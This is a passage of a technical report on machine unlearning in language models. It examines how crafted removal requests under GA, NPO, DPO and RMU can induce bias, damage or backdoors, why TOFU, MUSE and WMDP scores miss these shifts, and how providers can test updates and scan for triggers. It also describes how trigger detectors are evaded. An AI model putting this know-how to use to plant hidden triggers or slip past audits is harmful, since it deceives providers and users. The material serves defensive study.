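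Measurements on language models fit the prediction that NPO pushes a model much as GA does, but more gently. In the proxy attack by Li and colleagues, the subjects that the attacker targeted without naming lost about as much under NPO as under GA. In a LLaMA test that varied run length, the scores of unrelated entities fell by less than 0.10 under NPO but by as much as 0.135 under GA.

A larger $b$ in NPO should help. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* found that when $b$ is large, NPO affects both forgotten and retained material less and separates the two more clearly. A larger $b$ also slows removal, so the provider may need a longer run.

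A variant called SimNPO, introduced in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for length. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $|y|$ word pieces, and the optional margin in the loss is zero, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,b}}{1+\bar p^{\,b}} .$$

With $b = 1$, the second factor is about 0.95 for text with an average probability of 0.9 per piece, and 0.02 for text with an average of 0.01. SimNPO would therefore give gibberish little weight from the first step, whereas NPO gives it full weight. This could reduce the effect of some invented text, which matters because Kim and colleagues found that text the model barely knows can still produce large gradients. It would not help against fluent text that the model knows well. SimNPO also has no term that limits its distance from the original model,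 and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a sharp drop in general ability even with a retain loss.

### Replacement answers written by the requester

For a replacement answer $\tilde y$ and an original answer $y$, the gradient of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $w$ starts at one half and falls as the model comes to prefer the replacement. The first step therefore combines half a step of ordinary training on $\tilde y$ with half a step of GA on $y$. Simpler methods leave out the second part. Zhang and colleagues describe a loss that is just $-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$, the standard fine-tuning loss, and the *SoK* of Ren and colleagues lists a family of methods that fine-tune on deliberately incorrect answers.

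If the requester writes $\tilde y$, it becomes ordinary training data. Under GA, an attacker has to search for forget text whose gradient opposes that of the target $T$, and such text may not exist. With a replacement answer, the attacker can submit the target itself. For a small step of size $\eta$, the training half of DPO changes the target's loss by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|g_T\|^2 ,$$

which is never positive. The attacker needs neither the model's weights nor a gradient search. If the requester also controls the prompt, the pair can link any chosen input to any chosen output. Fine-tuning on such pairs can plant a backdoor, as the baseline test in *Forgetting to Forget* did.

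This risk is easy to overlook in correction requests. Someone who complains that a model has stated a false fact about them will naturally send their own version, and the provider might paste it into the training pair. It is safer for the provider to check the fact and write its own replacement, or to use a fixed set of neutral refusals.

Fixed refusals don't remove the danger completely, because the requester may still choose the prompts. In the common-word attack by Ren and colleagues, training LLaMA to answer "I don't know" made it much less useful on ordinary questions containing the chosen words. But a fixed refusal limits what the model can learn directly from the replacement answer, and a provider can test for needless refusals more easily than for an unknown lie. DPO also retains the half-step of GA and its side effects.

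### A target vector chosen by the provider

With RMU, the requester doesn't specify a replacement answer. RMU's random target usually produces damaged or meaningless output. For example, the attack by Chen and colleagues made a model lose the targeted answers.

The provider should draw the random vector after fixing the forget set and keep it private until the run ends. An attacker who knows the vector in advance can calculate the first gradient and tailor text to it. In the usual RMU recipe, every entry of the vector lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker can partly guess it. A guess with all entries equal would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the real vector.

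Random signs would remove this regularity. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a variant that sets each entry of the vector independently to $-1$ or $+1$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two such vectors typically have a cosine of about $\pm 0.02$. However, this variant also scales its target by an "importance map" computed from the forget text, so a requester who writes that text regains some influence. Nobody has tested whether either choice of vector weakens a crafted request.

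The vector also needs an audit trail, because whoever runs the unlearning could replace it with a concept vector, as Dang and colleagues did. A provider that hires a contractor should record how the contractor generated the vector and check that the published seed reproduces it.

### Retain data, step size and early stopping

A requester normally has no control over the retain set, so it is one of the provider's better tools. But a retain loss alone is not enough. Gradient difference includes one, and the common-word attack still reduced LLaMA's score on questions containing the chosen words from 0.683 to 0.160. Ren and colleagues point out that the retain set may not contain the words the attacker added. A provider can fill some of these gaps by searching the forget text for frequent words and phrases, then adding ordinary examples that use them.

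Updating fewer weights did not stop the attack either. Ren and colleagues repeated it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The score under gradient difference fell from 0.737 to 0.093.

Step size matters mainly because it affects how far the weights move in total. To first order, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the effect on the target unchanged, so a lower learning rate gives little protection if the provider runs for longer. Smaller steps let the provider check the model before it has moved far, and they make forecasts more accurate for both the provider and the attacker.

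Stopping unlearning early reduces the damage but also reduces the removal. In the run-length test by Li and colleagues, NPO followed the same pattern as GA, with falls of 0.78 for the targets and 0.72 for the requested names after eight passes. Ren and colleagues likewise found that the forget text and the added common words began to make models decline to answer at about the same point, between steps 10 and 20. Neither experiment had a stopping point that completed the removal and avoided the harm.

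It makes sense for a provider to stop unlearning once the model performs about as well on the forget text as on similar text it never saw. Training past that point adds steps in which a crafted request can implant a trigger or bias.

### Published tests and missing ones

The table covers language models only. "None" marks an empty cell.

| Method | Attacker and what they controlled | Model | Result | Source |
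|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Requester who chose or edited training records | Two Skywork reasoning models | Chosen wrong verdicts with matching rationales | Chen and colleagues |
| GA | Requester who chose names | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Lost knowledge of unnamed subjects | Li and colleagues |
| Gradient difference | Requester who edited forget text | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Lost ability on prompts with common words | Ren and colleagues |
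| GA with a KL term | Requester who chose training records | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B | Damaged reasoning, final answers intact | Chen and colleagues |
| NPO | Requester who chose names | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Lost knowledge of unnamed subjects | Li and colleagues |
| NPO | Requester who edited forget text | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Lost ability on prompts with common words | Ren and colleagues |
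| NPO | Requester trying to implant a chosen behaviour | None | None | None |
| NPO | Whoever ran the unlearning | ICLM-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, Zephyr-7B | Trigger restored removed content | *Forgetting to Forget* |
| "I don't know" training | Requester who edited forget text | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Lost ability on prompts with common words | Ren and colleagues |
| DPO, replacement written by the provider | Requester trying to implant a chosen behaviour | None | None | None |
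| DPO, replacement written by the requester | Requester trying to implant a chosen behaviour | None | None | None |
| RMU | Requester who chose training records | Mistral-7B | Lost targeted answers | Chen and colleagues |
| RMU | Requester trying to implant a chosen behaviour | None | None | None |
| RMU | Whoever ran the unlearning | ICLM-7B, Zephyr-7B | Trigger restored removed content | *Forgetting to Forget* |
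| RMU | Whoever ran the unlearning and chose the vector | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B | Slightly more truthful answers | Dang and colleagues |

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a requester, acting alone, tries to implant a chosen behaviour through NPO or DPO. The successful NPO backdoor required control of the retain loss, which an ordinary requester doesn't have. The table includes only one clear case of a requester installing a specific output, the wrong verdicts under GA, and it involved no trigger.

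Chen and colleagues say that their attack transfers between unlearning methods because the methods share optimisation objectives. But all their wrong verdicts came from GA, and with other methods they measured damage to reasoning or answers. The matching first gradient is a good reason to expect some transfer to NPO, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. The empty cells are not evidence that a method is safe.

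### Limiting the scope of forgetting

Ren and colleagues propose a remedy called Scope-aware Unlearning. An ordinary unlearning loss teaches the model to withhold an answer when it sees forget text, and to answer normally when it doesn't. It gives no example of what to do when a prompt contains both a forgotten subject and an unrelated question. The remedy supplies such examples by joining a forget prompt $x_f$ to a retain prompt $x$ and training the model to give the normal answer $y$ to the retain part:

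$$L_{\mathrm{unlearn}} + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\big].$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining the two prompts, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the new term. The provider can build these prompts during training from data it already has, without having to identify the words an attacker added.

The table gives ROUGE-L recall (from 0 to 1) on ordinary questions that contain the attacker's common words, after the provider unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU.

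| Model | Method | No attack | Attack | Attack with the scope term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Gradient difference | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA | "I don't know" training | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral | Gradient difference | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral | NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | "I don't know" training | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

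On LLaMA, the scope term fully reversed the measured damage. On Mistral, it reversed about a third of the damage under NPO and nearly half under gradient difference. It also worked better than a filter that removed the forget examples with the highest loss. Averaged over the three methods, the score on LLaMA was 0.671 with the scope term and 0.336 with the filter, and on Mistral it was 0.262 and 0.181.

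The remedy harms both removal and general ability more than Ren and colleagues suggest when they say it preserves them. Under gradient difference on LLaMA, the score on the forgotten material rose from 0.008 to 0.199, so the model revealed more of what the provider had tried to remove. Under NPO on Mistral, the score on questions without the added words fell from 0.584 to 0.438.

Ren and colleagues tested the remedy only against a general loss of ability, not against an implanted answer or trigger. The remedy might help if the trigger appears in the forget text, because the scope term would then train the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. A gradient search could still target a trigger that appears in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and the remedy has no direct way to cover such a trigger. It also has no direct way to cover the proxy attack, which damages a subject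 that is never mentioned in the request.

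## Why forget-quality scores miss the induced shift

After an unlearning update, a provider usually reports forget scores, which measure how well the model has lost the requested content, and utility scores, which measure how much general ability remains. A crafted request can leave both scores looking normal and still cause an induced shift, which is any change in the model's behaviour outside the requested content. The scores can miss this shift because of which questions the tests include and how the answers are combined.

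### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They then had the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, a forget set of 40, 200 or 400 questions. For comparison, they trained a retain model on the remaining authors only.

The truth ratio measures whether a model still prefers the right answer to wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of five false answers in a similar form. Then

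$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of word pieces in an answer. The exponent corrects for length. If the corrected probability is 0.6 for the paraphrase and averages 0.3 for the false answers, the ratio is 0.5. A model that knows the answer has a ratio well below 1, and a model with no idea should be near 1. The test uses a paraphrase because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

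Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retain model. Let $F_u(r)$ be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_r(r)$ the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_r \big|F_u(r) - F_r(r)\big| .$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models.

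A high p-value may also mean that there were too few questions. With 40 questions, the gap has to reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05, while with 400, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The test also compares the two sets of ratios without matching them by question, so two models can have different ratios on every question and still get a perfect score if the same values occur in both sets. In one of Maini and colleagues' checks, Llama-2-7B and Phi, two models of different designs trained on the same authors, had a p-value of 0.90 on questions about those authors. This is the intended result, because the test is meant to detect differences in training data, but it shows that two models can get a high score without behaving alike.

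*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changes significantly depending on whether the test uses the original answer or its paraphrase as the reference.

TOFU's utility score covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts. On each of these three sets, it averages the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, and a rescaled truth ratio. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine averages, which falls sharply if any one is low. With eight averages at 0.8 and one at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.45, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary mean. The score therefore drops noticeably when the model fails across a whole question set, but a few wrong answers within a set barely change its average.

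### MUSE's recall and privacy scores

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) define three scores for forgetting. Verbatim recall gives the model the first $l$ word pieces of a forget passage and compares its continuation with the real one:

$$\mathrm{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f} \mathrm{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big).$$

Knowledge recall also uses ROUGE, the measure of shared wording, but applies it to the model's answers to questions about the forget text, averaged over all the questions:

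$$\mathrm{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q} \mathrm{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big).$$

Privacy leakage uses a membership inference test, which judges from how well a model predicts a text whether that text was in its training data. Let AUC be the chance that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. Then

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}.$$

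A negative value means that the forget text can still be identified as training data. A positive value means that unlearning has made the text abnormally unfamiliar to the model, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, so an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.70 would score about +49 per cent.

A model trained without the forgotten articles could still guess some words and facts, scoring 20.8 out of 100 for verbatim recall and 33.1 for knowledge, so the lowest recall score isn't the best one. Gradient ascent (GA) without a retain loss scored zero on both, and its privacy leakage of 5.2 per cent was the closest to zero of the eight methods tested on the news. Despite these forget scores, the model was useless because it also scored zero on questions about the retained articles, which MUSE uses as its utility score.

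### WMDP and MMLU accuracy

The 2024 version of WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and reports the share of correct answers. A score near the 25 per cent expected from guessing counts as successful removal. The paper measures utility in the same way with MMLU, where a high score is the aim.

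| Score | Inputs | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget quality | Questions about the forgotten authors | Truth ratios on all those questions, compared with a retain model |
| TOFU utility | Questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts | Nine averages, three for each set |
| MUSE verbatim recall | Openings of forget passages | Overlap with the real continuation, averaged over passages |
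| MUSE knowledge recall | Questions about the forget text | Overlap with the reference answer, averaged over questions |
| MUSE privacy leakage | Forget passages and passages the model never saw | One ranking probability, compared with a retrained model |
| MUSE utility | Questions about the retain text | Overlap with the reference answer, averaged over questions |
| WMDP accuracy | Questions in three hazardous fields | Share of correct answers, usually for each field |
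| MMLU accuracy | 14,042 questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct answers |

### Forget scores cover only the requested content

The forget scores use only inputs about the content to be removed, apart from the unseen passages in the privacy test. If a request to remove one company's documents makes the model give wrong answers about a different company, these scores can all stay the same.

A requester may also influence the test. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write MUSE's questions from excerpts of the forget text. A provider that does the same with submitted text will test the model on whatever the requester chose to include, and an attacker has an incentive to leave out the real target.

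### Small changes disappear in an average

Suppose that an update turns 20 correct answers on MMLU into wrong ones. The score falls by

$$\frac{20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.0014,$$

or 0.14 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.004$$

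for a model with 60 per cent accuracy. This is about 0.4 points, or nearly three times the drop.

A provider can remove the variation from sampling questions by asking the same ones before and after the update. But benign unlearning also changes many answers. If it changes 1,000, and each is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the net change is typically about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ answers, or 0.23 points, so twenty extra wrong answers would still not stand out in the total.

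An average score can hide much larger losses on individual subjects. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reproduce results for representation misdirection (RMU) on Zephyr-7B. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, but accuracy on virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, no better than guessing, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65 to 45 per cent. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the virology drop would lower the overall score by less than half a point. Li, Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CUT, an earlier form of their method. They partly blamed its retain set of general Wikipedia text, which could not show the model exactly which knowledge to keep.

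Honest updates often do so much damage that an attacker's additional effect would be hard to see. On MUSE's news articles, negative preference optimization (NPO) with a KL retain loss reduced the score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 45.4. Lee and colleagues also found that utility fell further with larger forget sets and with successive requests. A provider that expects such losses has little reason to investigate a further drop of one or two points.

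### The tests leave out the trigger and the target

Averaging would matter less if the tests contained the inputs that the attacker cares about. Suppose that an update changes the response to one prompt in every 10,000, and the provider draws 10,000 prompts at random from the same population. The chance that it misses every affected prompt is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37 .$$

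If the fault affects one prompt in 10,000, the provider needs to test about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected prompt, and it must also notice that the answer is wrong. Users would find the fault much sooner, because a service that handles ten million prompts a day would receive about 1,000 affected ones.

Triggers are harder to find because the attacker can choose a phrase that almost nobody uses. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a billion, a random test of 10,000 prompts has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Standard benchmarks reuse fixed questions in fixed formats, so they can't replace a random sample. An attacker can also read the public ones and choose a trigger or target that appears in none of them.

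This is why MUSE's forget scores for the books barely differed between the backdoored NPO model in *Forgetting to Forget* and one without a backdoor until the trigger appeared. It is also why WMDP and MMLU accuracy hardly changed when Dang and colleagues shifted a model's sentiment.

### A match with a retrained model can hide a backdoor

TOFU and MUSE both compare the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. This is a sensible standard for removal, but it fails against a camouflage attack, in which the retrained model has the backdoor too. Under exact unlearning, for any trigger $t$ and attacker's output $y$,

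$$\Pr\big[\Theta'(t) = y\big] = \Pr\big[\Theta_R(t) = y\big].$$

A trigger that works on 80 per cent of retrained models will also work on 80 per cent of exactly unlearned ones, so a closer match to retraining only makes it more certain that the attack has succeeded.

Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and a retrained copy on the forget questions only, so it does not measure the rest of the model's behaviour. A match across all behaviour would rule out any behaviour that a request containing invented text had installed. Outside research, though, providers of large models rarely have a retrained copy to compare against.

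### What critics of the benchmarks found

Thaker and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning. They found that 82 per cent tested unlearning with separate forget and retain questions, and that almost half used one of five benchmarks. They then changed the benchmark questions in small ways that an ordinary user might.

In the first experiment, each prompt combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors did well on retain questions alone, but often refused to answer either question when a prompt contained both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, had the same problem, though in one published example it answered both questions correctly, revealing information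 about the forgotten author. GA was more stable, but its scores were lower to begin with.

The second experiment is closer to an induced shift. In each MMLU question, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the WMDP forget text. They excluded questions where the new option might be correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions, but the RMU model's overall accuracy fell by 28 per cent, to near the level of guessing. A version with extra adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category tested.

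A single term in the prompt made these models' answers on unrelated subjects worse, even though nobody had planted a trigger. The standard MMLU questions did not reveal this because few contain the term. The result supports the concern behind the common-word attack by Ren and colleagues, although it shows a general loss of ability rather than an output that somebody chose.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a provider can do well on TOFU without unlearning anything. They built a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged and refuses to answer whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or the answer. It refused at least 99.7 per cent of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. On WMDP, they found that ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in the standard heading above many MMLU questions. Without the heading, its accuracy fell to 37 per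 cent, worse than guessing.

In these experiments, a person queries an unlearned model rather than submitting a harmful removal request. The results are strong evidence that good scores may not hold when the wording changes, but they don't measure how often the scores would miss an implanted behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues argue that low forget scores are poor evidence of removal. A model that refuses every question can get a ROUGE score near zero, while a model properly retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers. They note that several later studies use TOFU but omit the retrained model, and so count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. RWKU, a benchmark on famous people, has no retrained model for comparison.

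A model can have a high forget quality and still reveal what it was meant to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues unlearned two TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using NPO, RMU and two other methods that change weights. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts to extract the forgotten answers, for example through role play or sentence completion. Several methods had a forget quality above 0.91, yet between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of the responses leaked forgotten content, compared with 87.5 per cent before unlearning.

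These rates may overstate how much useful information was recovered. An automated judge counted any response with a leakage score above 0.2 as a success, and it agreed with a human check in only seven of ten cases. The test covers just 40 questions. Just translating the questions into other languages produced leakage in 2.95 per cent of cases, so the result depends heavily on the adversarial prompts.

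Gupta and colleagues' attack success rate measures recovered knowledge, so it would not detect a new false answer or a response to a hidden trigger. The questions that Ko and colleagues generated come closer to testing for induced shifts, but they check for lost knowledge rather than behaviour an attacker has chosen.

### Scores designed to measure removal

In fairness, these benchmarks' designers set out to measure removal, so a test of whether a model remembers an author can't be expected to detect a trigger phrase. Maini and colleagues limit TOFU to forgetting everything about particular people, and exclude changes to a model's general behaviour. The WMDP paper warns that relying on its benchmark alone may give a false sense of safety.

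The scores do expose many failures of removal. On MUSE's news articles, a method that subtracts weight changes learned from the forget text left verbatim recall at 57.2, close to the original model's 58.4. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 especially sensitive biology questions private and found similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that WMDP measures the wider knowledge it stands for, at least when the format stays the same.

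Given what Gupta and colleagues found, the reply is weaker when a provider uses a forget score to claim that nobody can recover the content. It is weakest for utility scores, because providers use them as evidence about the rest of the model. The *SoK* of Ren and colleagues defines utility as the ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set. MMLU samples 57 subjects in a single format, so a stable score is good evidence that the update caused no broad loss of academic knowledge, but it can't show that the update changed nothing outside the forget set.

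## Testing the unlearned model and undoing a bad update

The standard scores give little information about how the model behaves on subjects outside the unlearning request. To find a shift that the request caused in those subjects, a provider has to compare the updated model's responses with those of the model it replaces, prompt by prompt, before releasing the update.

### Comparing the old and new models

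Before the update, the provider should save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's weights. It should also record the forget set, the retain set, the loss, the random seed and the number of steps, because it may have to repeat the run without one of the requests. The checkpoint still contains everything the requesters wanted removed, so the provider should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

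After the update, the provider runs the original and updated models on the same prompts with random sampling switched off, so that differences in the answers come from the weights. A person or another language model grades each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The provider counts improved and worsened answers separately, because 14 of each would cancel out in a single average. Automated graders make mistakes, so a person should read the changed answers.

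The provider should test the model in the form it will release. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a little more fine-tuning or after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. These steps might also change an induced shift.

### Choosing the prompts

Some prompts should cover subjects that the model represents similarly to the requested content. The provider can rank candidate subjects using Li and colleagues' overlap measure, then ask several questions about each of the highest-ranked. It should also include some low-ranked subjects, since Kim and colleagues found almost as much damage to unrelated subjects as to related ones.

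The provider should next test the model on a fixed list of sensitive people and groups. A provider that keeps a list of protected subjects for SAUP can reuse that list. Using the same list after every update lets the provider see small shifts accumulate over several months. The list should stay private so that attackers can't plan around it.

A sentiment pair is two prompts that differ only in a name, such as requests to review the same kettle under two manufacturers' names, or to assess the same job application under two people's names. The provider measures bias directly by checking whether the model favours one name more after the update than before.

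The provider should also ask the forget-set questions again with varied openings, such as greetings, dates, standard instructions and short random strings. In *Forgetting to Forget*, the trigger recovered whole passages only when it was at the start of the prompt, so the opening is the best place to look for that kind of backdoor. The provider can block attention to the first few positions and check whether the answers change. It is also worth rewording and translating the questions, since Yoon and colleagues note that such simple changes often recover forgotten content.

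Reading answers takes time, but computing activations is cheap, so a provider can use activations to decide which answers to read. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, define the shift that training causes in one component $\ell$ of a model on a prompt $x$ as

$$d^{(\ell)}(x) = \delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\big),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_T$ are the component's activations at the last word piece before and after training, and $\delta$ is a measure of distance. They used it to compare ways of removing backdoors. A provider could use it to sort 100,000 ordinary prompts and read the answers to the few hundred with the largest shifts. Prompts about the requested content will naturally rank high, so the interesting ones are those about something else.

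### Running a control update

Any unlearning run changes some unrelated answers. The provider can find out how many by unlearning a random set of records on a private copy of the checkpoint used for the real request. This control should match the real request in number of records, text length and training settings. It should also reach a similar degree of forgetting, since a control that barely removes anything will make the real update look worse than it is. If the request consists of names, the control should use random names.

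Bouger and colleagues planted eight triggers in language models, then trained copies to ignore one trigger at a time. Other triggers often stopped working too. A control copy, trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, kept all its backdoors, so they could rule out ordinary forgetting as the explanation.

One control gives only a rough idea of what is normal. With 19 controls, the provider can compare the largest shift on any tested subject after the real update with the largest shift in each control run. If the real request were no different from the random ones, its largest shift would exceed all 19 only one time in 20. This comparison also accounts for the number of subjects tested, because each control had the same number of chances to produce a large shift. Nineteen extra runs may be practical for a short update to a small model, but not for a large model. A provider that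 pools requests into monthly updates needs only one set of controls a month.

A shift well beyond the controls doesn't prove malice, since an honest request can cause one too, but the provider should hold back the release either way.

### An example with 200 prompts

Suppose a provider tests 50 subjects with 200 prompts each. On one subject, a kettle manufacturer, 14 answers change from unfavourable to favourable after the update and 3 change from favourable to unfavourable. The other 183 stay the same.

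McNemar's test uses only the 17 answers that changed. If the update had no slant, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{17} = \frac{2 \times 834}{131{,}072} \approx 0.013 .$$

This p-value would be suggestive if the provider had tested only one subject, since many researchers treat anything below 0.05 as notable, but it tested 50. If the update had no slant on any of them and the subjects were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be as high as 47 per cent. The usual correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.001 that this result doesn't meet. With 17 changed answers, only a split of 16 to 1 or 17 to 0 would meet it.

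Before releasing the model or accusing the requester, the provider should write new prompts about the manufacturer and run both models again. The new test covers one subject, chosen beforehand, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies. If 400 new prompts produce changes at the same rate, the split will be 28 to 6 and the p-value about 0.0002. If the first result was a fluke, the new split will probably be close to even. The 400 prompts must be separate questions, because the test assumes independent answers and 400 rewordings of ten questions provide much less information.

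The provider should also test the control updates on these prompts. If they also produce splits such as 13 to 4, unlearning in general, rather than this request, is making the model's answers more favorable to this manufacturer. If the slant persists on new prompts and is absent from the controls, the provider should discard the update and examine the request.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

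Comparing answers reveals a trigger only if one of the prompts contains it, and random prompts almost never will. Researchers have recently published several methods that search a language model for unknown triggers.

*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce these examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings by their effect on the model's output and attention.

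Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. The raw scores are almost useless, because rankings from two unrelated clean models correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score over about five clean fine-tuned models and divides by the standard deviation. A provider's control updates could serve as these clean models.

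*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Model size (parameters) |
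|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Khilar | 14 of 14, with a piece of the trigger ranked first | 0 of 6 clean models after rescaling, 2 of 6 before | About 360 million |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 of 8 ranked above chance | Not applicable, as it gives a ranking and no verdict | 7 to 9 billion |

The scanner's results come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover backdoors with a fixed output. On six models backdoored to write insecure code, a more varied behaviour, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 25 per cent.

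None of these tests used a backdoor installed through a removal request, which matters most for the scanner. A requester who uses gradient matching never shows the model an example of the trigger, so the scanner may have nothing to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation even in a backdoor they had trained directly. The scanner should be more useful against a camouflage attack, in which the training data did contain the poisoned examples.

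Khilar's method has been tested only on small models, and attackers who know about it can defeat it with little effort. When Khilar added the detection score to the backdoor's training loss as a penalty, the method found neither of the two triggers at any penalty strength, and both backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites a different kind of detector, which classifies weights as clean or poisoned. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Success on small models may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will work on the models that large providers sell.

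The ranking that Haselhorst and colleagues produce works best for triggers with a meaning. One of their backdoors fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and general prompts about Harry Potter also ranked high, which would give an auditor a strong hint. An arbitrary string has no related prompts to provide such a hint. They argue that attackers can't evade the method without ruining the backdoor, but their own figures support this less clearly. In one test, an evasive version still fired on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, which would be enough for many attackers, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st out of 518.

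Knowing the harmful behaviour isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a meaningful trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the search found mostly gibberish strings that looked little like the planted triggers, yet their average success rate was less than 5 per cent lower than that of the planted ones. Blocking the original phrase would therefore leave other ways to trigger the behaviour. Ordinary models also misbehave on some strings, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack by itself. The provider should try the string on the checkpoint saved before the update. If it works equally well there, the update didn't cause the problem.

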